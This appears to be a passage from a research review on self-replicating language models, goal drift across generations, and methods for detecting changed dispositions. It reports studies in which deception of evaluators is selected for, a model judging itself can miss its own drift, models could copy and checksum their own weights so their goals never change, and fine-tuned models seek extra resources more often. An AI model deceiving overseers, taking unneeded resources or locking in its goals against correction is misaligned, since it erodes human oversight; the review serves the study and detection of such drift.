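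Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, is more informative about which traits last. In the main experiments, the genome is a short program that trains a new language model to write out the same program. Mistakes in the writing are the mutations. Hintze gave three lineages different extra material to carry:

| Material | Did it affect selection? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for catching falling blocks in a simple game | Yes | The score rose from 47.5% to 100% in 107 generations |
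| 100 facts in the form of questions and answers | No | After 300 generations, 26 facts contained mutations, and the model answered 84 questions correctly |
| A short story | No | After 300 generations, the story had shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes and its meaning had drifted steadily |

The loss of 26 facts in 300 generations is a rate of about 0.1% per generation. At that rate, half the facts would contain mutations after about 690 generations. Parts of the copying program also drifted. In the game-playing lineage, where the resources needed to make a copy did not affect selection, one mutation doubled them for most descendants.

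The selection criterion can also destroy a population. When Hintze selected for copying speed alone, a mutant that barely trained its offspring was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100. Its offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

In a separate experiment, offspring inherited the weights directly. The ancestor had 10,761 weights, and its program changed about one of them at random in each copy. Some lineages accumulated so many harmful mutations that they collapsed, some stopped changing, and others improved a little and then stalled. So lineages that inherit weights have not yet kept evolving, at least in networks this small.

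### Which goals would last

If goals behave like the material in these lineages, selection will preserve only the goals that affect which models get copied. At present, people choose which models to copy, and they tend to keep those that score well, cost little to run, follow instructions and pass safety tests. A goal that rarely affects these visible traits can therefore drift.

The analogy is limited because a fact occupies one line of a text genome, while a goal may involve many weights, and because each result in the table comes from a single lineage.

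Selection for ability would also protect a goal if the two depended on the same weights, because most changes that damaged the goal would also make the model less capable. The tendency to keep working on a difficult task may be protected in this way. Refusals seem easier to separate from ability. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3 14B lost nearly all its refusals and kept its skills.

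Copies could also check and repair themselves. An AI agent with access to its own weights could copy the file and compare checksums. Unlike an organism, it could reduce its mutation rate to zero this way, and its goals would survive unchanged, whether good or bad. Selection also favors accurate copying. In one of Hintze's populations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% in 16 generations. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* describes a similar response in poliovirus, which evolved more accurate copying when researchers exposed it to a drug that causes mutations.

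But exact copying also rules out improvement. An agent that wanted a more capable successor would have to retrain or redesign it, which could change its goals.

Partial repair can limit drift without stopping change. If each generation removes 10% of the accumulated difference from the original before adding its own error, random errors level off at about 2.3σ and consistent ones at 10σ. With σ = 0.001, these limits are 0.0023 and 0.01. Merging each generation with the original model would provide this kind of repair.

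Repair also depends on a reliable check for drift. Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) that asking a model whether it has changed is not enough, because its answer comes from the same weights that may have changed.

### Simulations and arguments about evolving values

Several papers from 2026 study what happens when AI systems help design their successors. Lo and Zhao, Harris and Eicher base their results on mathematical models or simulations, not on measurements of trained language models.

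*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models individuals that choose between two actions. A change in the environment raises the best probability of choosing the first action from 0.4 to 0.6. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behavior. Recovering 99% of the lost growth takes about 145 generations with natural selection alone, 22 if individuals also pass on what they learn, and about 6 if they also create and evaluate modified versions of themselves.

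Self-modification is the fastest method, but this also makes it the quickest to go wrong. If the evaluation rewards the wrong probability, the agents converge on that value, and they get there sooner if they test more versions. Natural selection can still correct the population if some members have kept the right behavior and reproduction depends on real outcomes. The correction can be slow: with a target of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the formula implies that the remaining loss eventually halves only about every 68 generations.

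*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with a branching tree of designs that AI systems choose for their successors. If deceiving human evaluators helps a system reproduce more than its real ability alone would, evolution selects for both ability and deception.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treats each model as a collection of beliefs. Every belief has an effect on test scores and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises test scores but has negative true value. If ρ is the correlation between the two effects, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

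1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. In the simplest simulation, selection on test scores raised the share to about 35% when ρ was 0, while perfect tests eliminated deceptive beliefs.

With mutation, stronger selection raised test scores but slightly lowered true value. Tests that became better at detecting true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining mutation with better detection and changing test questions reduced the share by 8.7 points without significantly lowering scores.

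These sizes depend heavily on Eicher's assumptions. Beliefs act independently, and in the more complex simulations the deceptive group has the same average effect on test scores as the beneficial group. Selection can therefore barely separate the two groups at first. The simulations show that deceptive traits can spread under imperfect tests, but not how common such traits would be in real models.

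In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a more reassuring philosophical argument that language models lack drives for survival and dominance. Living things have these drives because natural selection favored organisms that maintained themselves, whereas language models produce outputs for people and take their goals from prompts. The argument is strongest for models that people build and copy. It is less reassuring about systems that compete to copy themselves, because selection could favor similar drives in them.

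Self-copying of this kind is already possible on a small scale. Hintze asked nine leading models to write a program that trains a small language model to reproduce the program. Five succeeded, and the models their programs trained also reproduced. Passing on all of a model's knowledge is much harder. Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, needed billions of tokens and days of computing to teach its child only part of what it knew. Reproducing large models this way still takes too many resources to be practical, Hintze concludes, though copying the weight file takes few.

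### Detecting a changed disposition

Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as accepting shutdown or refusing dangerous requests. The study's method for detecting changes is modeled on the calibration of laboratory instruments. First, the same model answers every question twice, which shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Then fine-tuning on known shares of harmful data shows how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

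One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tests whether a model declines resources, access or influence that its task does not require. The test could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5 9B when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, its answers varied more, and the smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 8 points. Most of the uncertainty came from randomness in the model's answers rather than from the language model that judged them, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the judge would. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

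To create changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows how often each model gave harmful medical advice and how much less often it declined the extra resources or influence than a model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Change with reasoning (points) | Change without reasoning (points) | Harmful advice with reasoning | Harmful advice without reasoning |
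|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model looked unchanged until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights gave much worse answers. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activity with reasoning off and found that it changed steadily as the share of harmful data rose. The reasoning text was about as well aligned as the final answers, so the model does not seem to have been hiding bad intentions behind good replies. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler hid about half as much of the change as real reasoning did, although that estimate is less certain.

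A lineage could therefore accumulate a change that nobody notices until an operator turns reasoning off to save money. An overall score can also miss a change. In a preliminary test of seven tendencies, it did not move even though two shifted clearly. Any test based on questions can fail if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out.

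Comparing each model only with its parent can miss gradual drift. If the smallest change a test can detect is 3 percentage points, the test will usually miss a drift of 1 point per generation. Developers therefore need to keep the original weights and test every generation against them, with the same questions and settings.
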